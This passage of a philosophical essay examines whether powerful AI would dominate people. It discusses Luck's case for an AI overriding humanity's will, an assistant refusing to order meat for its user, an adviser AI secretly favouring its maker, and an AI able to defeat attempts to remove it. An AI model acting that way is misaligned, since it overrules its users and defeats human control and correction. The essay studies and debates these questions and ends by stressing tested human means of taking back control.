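Sparrow's conclusion doesn't depend on how people feel, but one of the supporting arguments does. Sparrow notes that Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye works only if people usually have an accurate sense of their relationships with others. That assumption may be reasonable for a worker and a boss, but it is doubtful for chatbot users who adopt false beliefs and still rate the conversation highly.

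Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. A perfectly good God would also have power that we couldn't check, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck thinks we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping us for the right reasons. In one thought experiment, a corrupted humanity decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. An AI that can never act against humanity's interests lets this happen, while one that can prevents it.

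The example is partly persuasive, because if all of humanity had agreed on something monstrous, no human court or election would stop it. But the example assumes that the AI is right, and people living under a real one would have to work out for themselves whether it was. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent, and Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pet. They disagree more about whether domination could ever be acceptable than about whether we would be dominated.

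### Power through the choice of an AI's values

An AI much weaker than a superintelligence can also restrict people, when its makers decide what it will refuse to do. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an assistant that won't order meat because its values forbid it. They argue that if this is coercion, the coercer is whoever chose the AI's values, not the AI itself. They compare it to an abusive partner controlling someone's bank account, since both use a tool to control a person.

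Whether an AI shopping assistant that won't buy meat is coercing its customer depends on the alternatives. A customer who can easily buy meat elsewhere, or use another assistant, is in the same position as someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. If everybody has to shop through that one assistant, the customer has lost a real freedom.

One remedy is to let everyone whom an AI affects vote on its values. The difficulties, according to Steingrüber and Baum, are that the voting rules need a justification everyone could accept, and that people may agree on so little that someone still has to choose the remaining values. Keeping several differently designed AIs available could prevent coercion even if experts chose the values. That only works if the AIs really differ, and even the Chinese models in Haslett and colleagues' study answered more like Americans. Having several AIs available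 also doesn't help an employee whose job requires a particular one.

### When handing over a decision is not domination

People have good reasons to let others decide for them. Patients follow a doctor's advice because the doctor knows more, and most would be worse off if they worked out their own treatment. An AI may know more than the doctor. Someone who lets an AI manage their savings to have more time with their children is using their freedom, and an AI that refused to help in order to protect their independence would be overruling them.

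Whether such an arrangement is domination depends partly on whether the saver knows what the AI decides, how well it has done and whose interests it serves. If the AI secretly favours its maker's investments, the saver has not agreed to this.

The ability to leave also matters, provided that leaving is practical. A saver has strong leverage over an adviser if they can switch to another in an afternoon, but not if switching costs a third of their money or every other adviser follows the same rules.

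The saver must also be able to take the decision back in practice, and a legal right to do so isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues don't regard losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and point out that sailors who use GPS can manage without knowing how to navigate by the stars. That is true while GPS works and nobody abuses control of it, but a sailor who has forgotten every other method can't stop relying on it in the middle of the ocean. Some Claude users were already asking whether to shower or eat first. They could close the window at any time, but may not have felt they had much choice.

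If all these protections are real, the AI's power is checked and not hard to escape, so the arrangement isn't domination just because the AI makes most of the decisions. Consent at the start isn't enough, since a monk who joined willingly can still be dominated if he can no longer afford to leave. The conditions are harder to meet for a whole country, because few people can emigrate to escape a policy, and a vote to put an AI in charge also binds those who voted against it and children, who couldn't vote.

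Sparrow's worry still applies to very capable systems, because an AI that could defeat any attempt to remove it could also make exit and revocation meaningless. People therefore need ways to take back control that don't depend on the AI's cooperation, and they need to test them while they can still fix what goes wrong. For example, the city that lets an AI allocate its housing could have its staff do the job themselves for one month every year.
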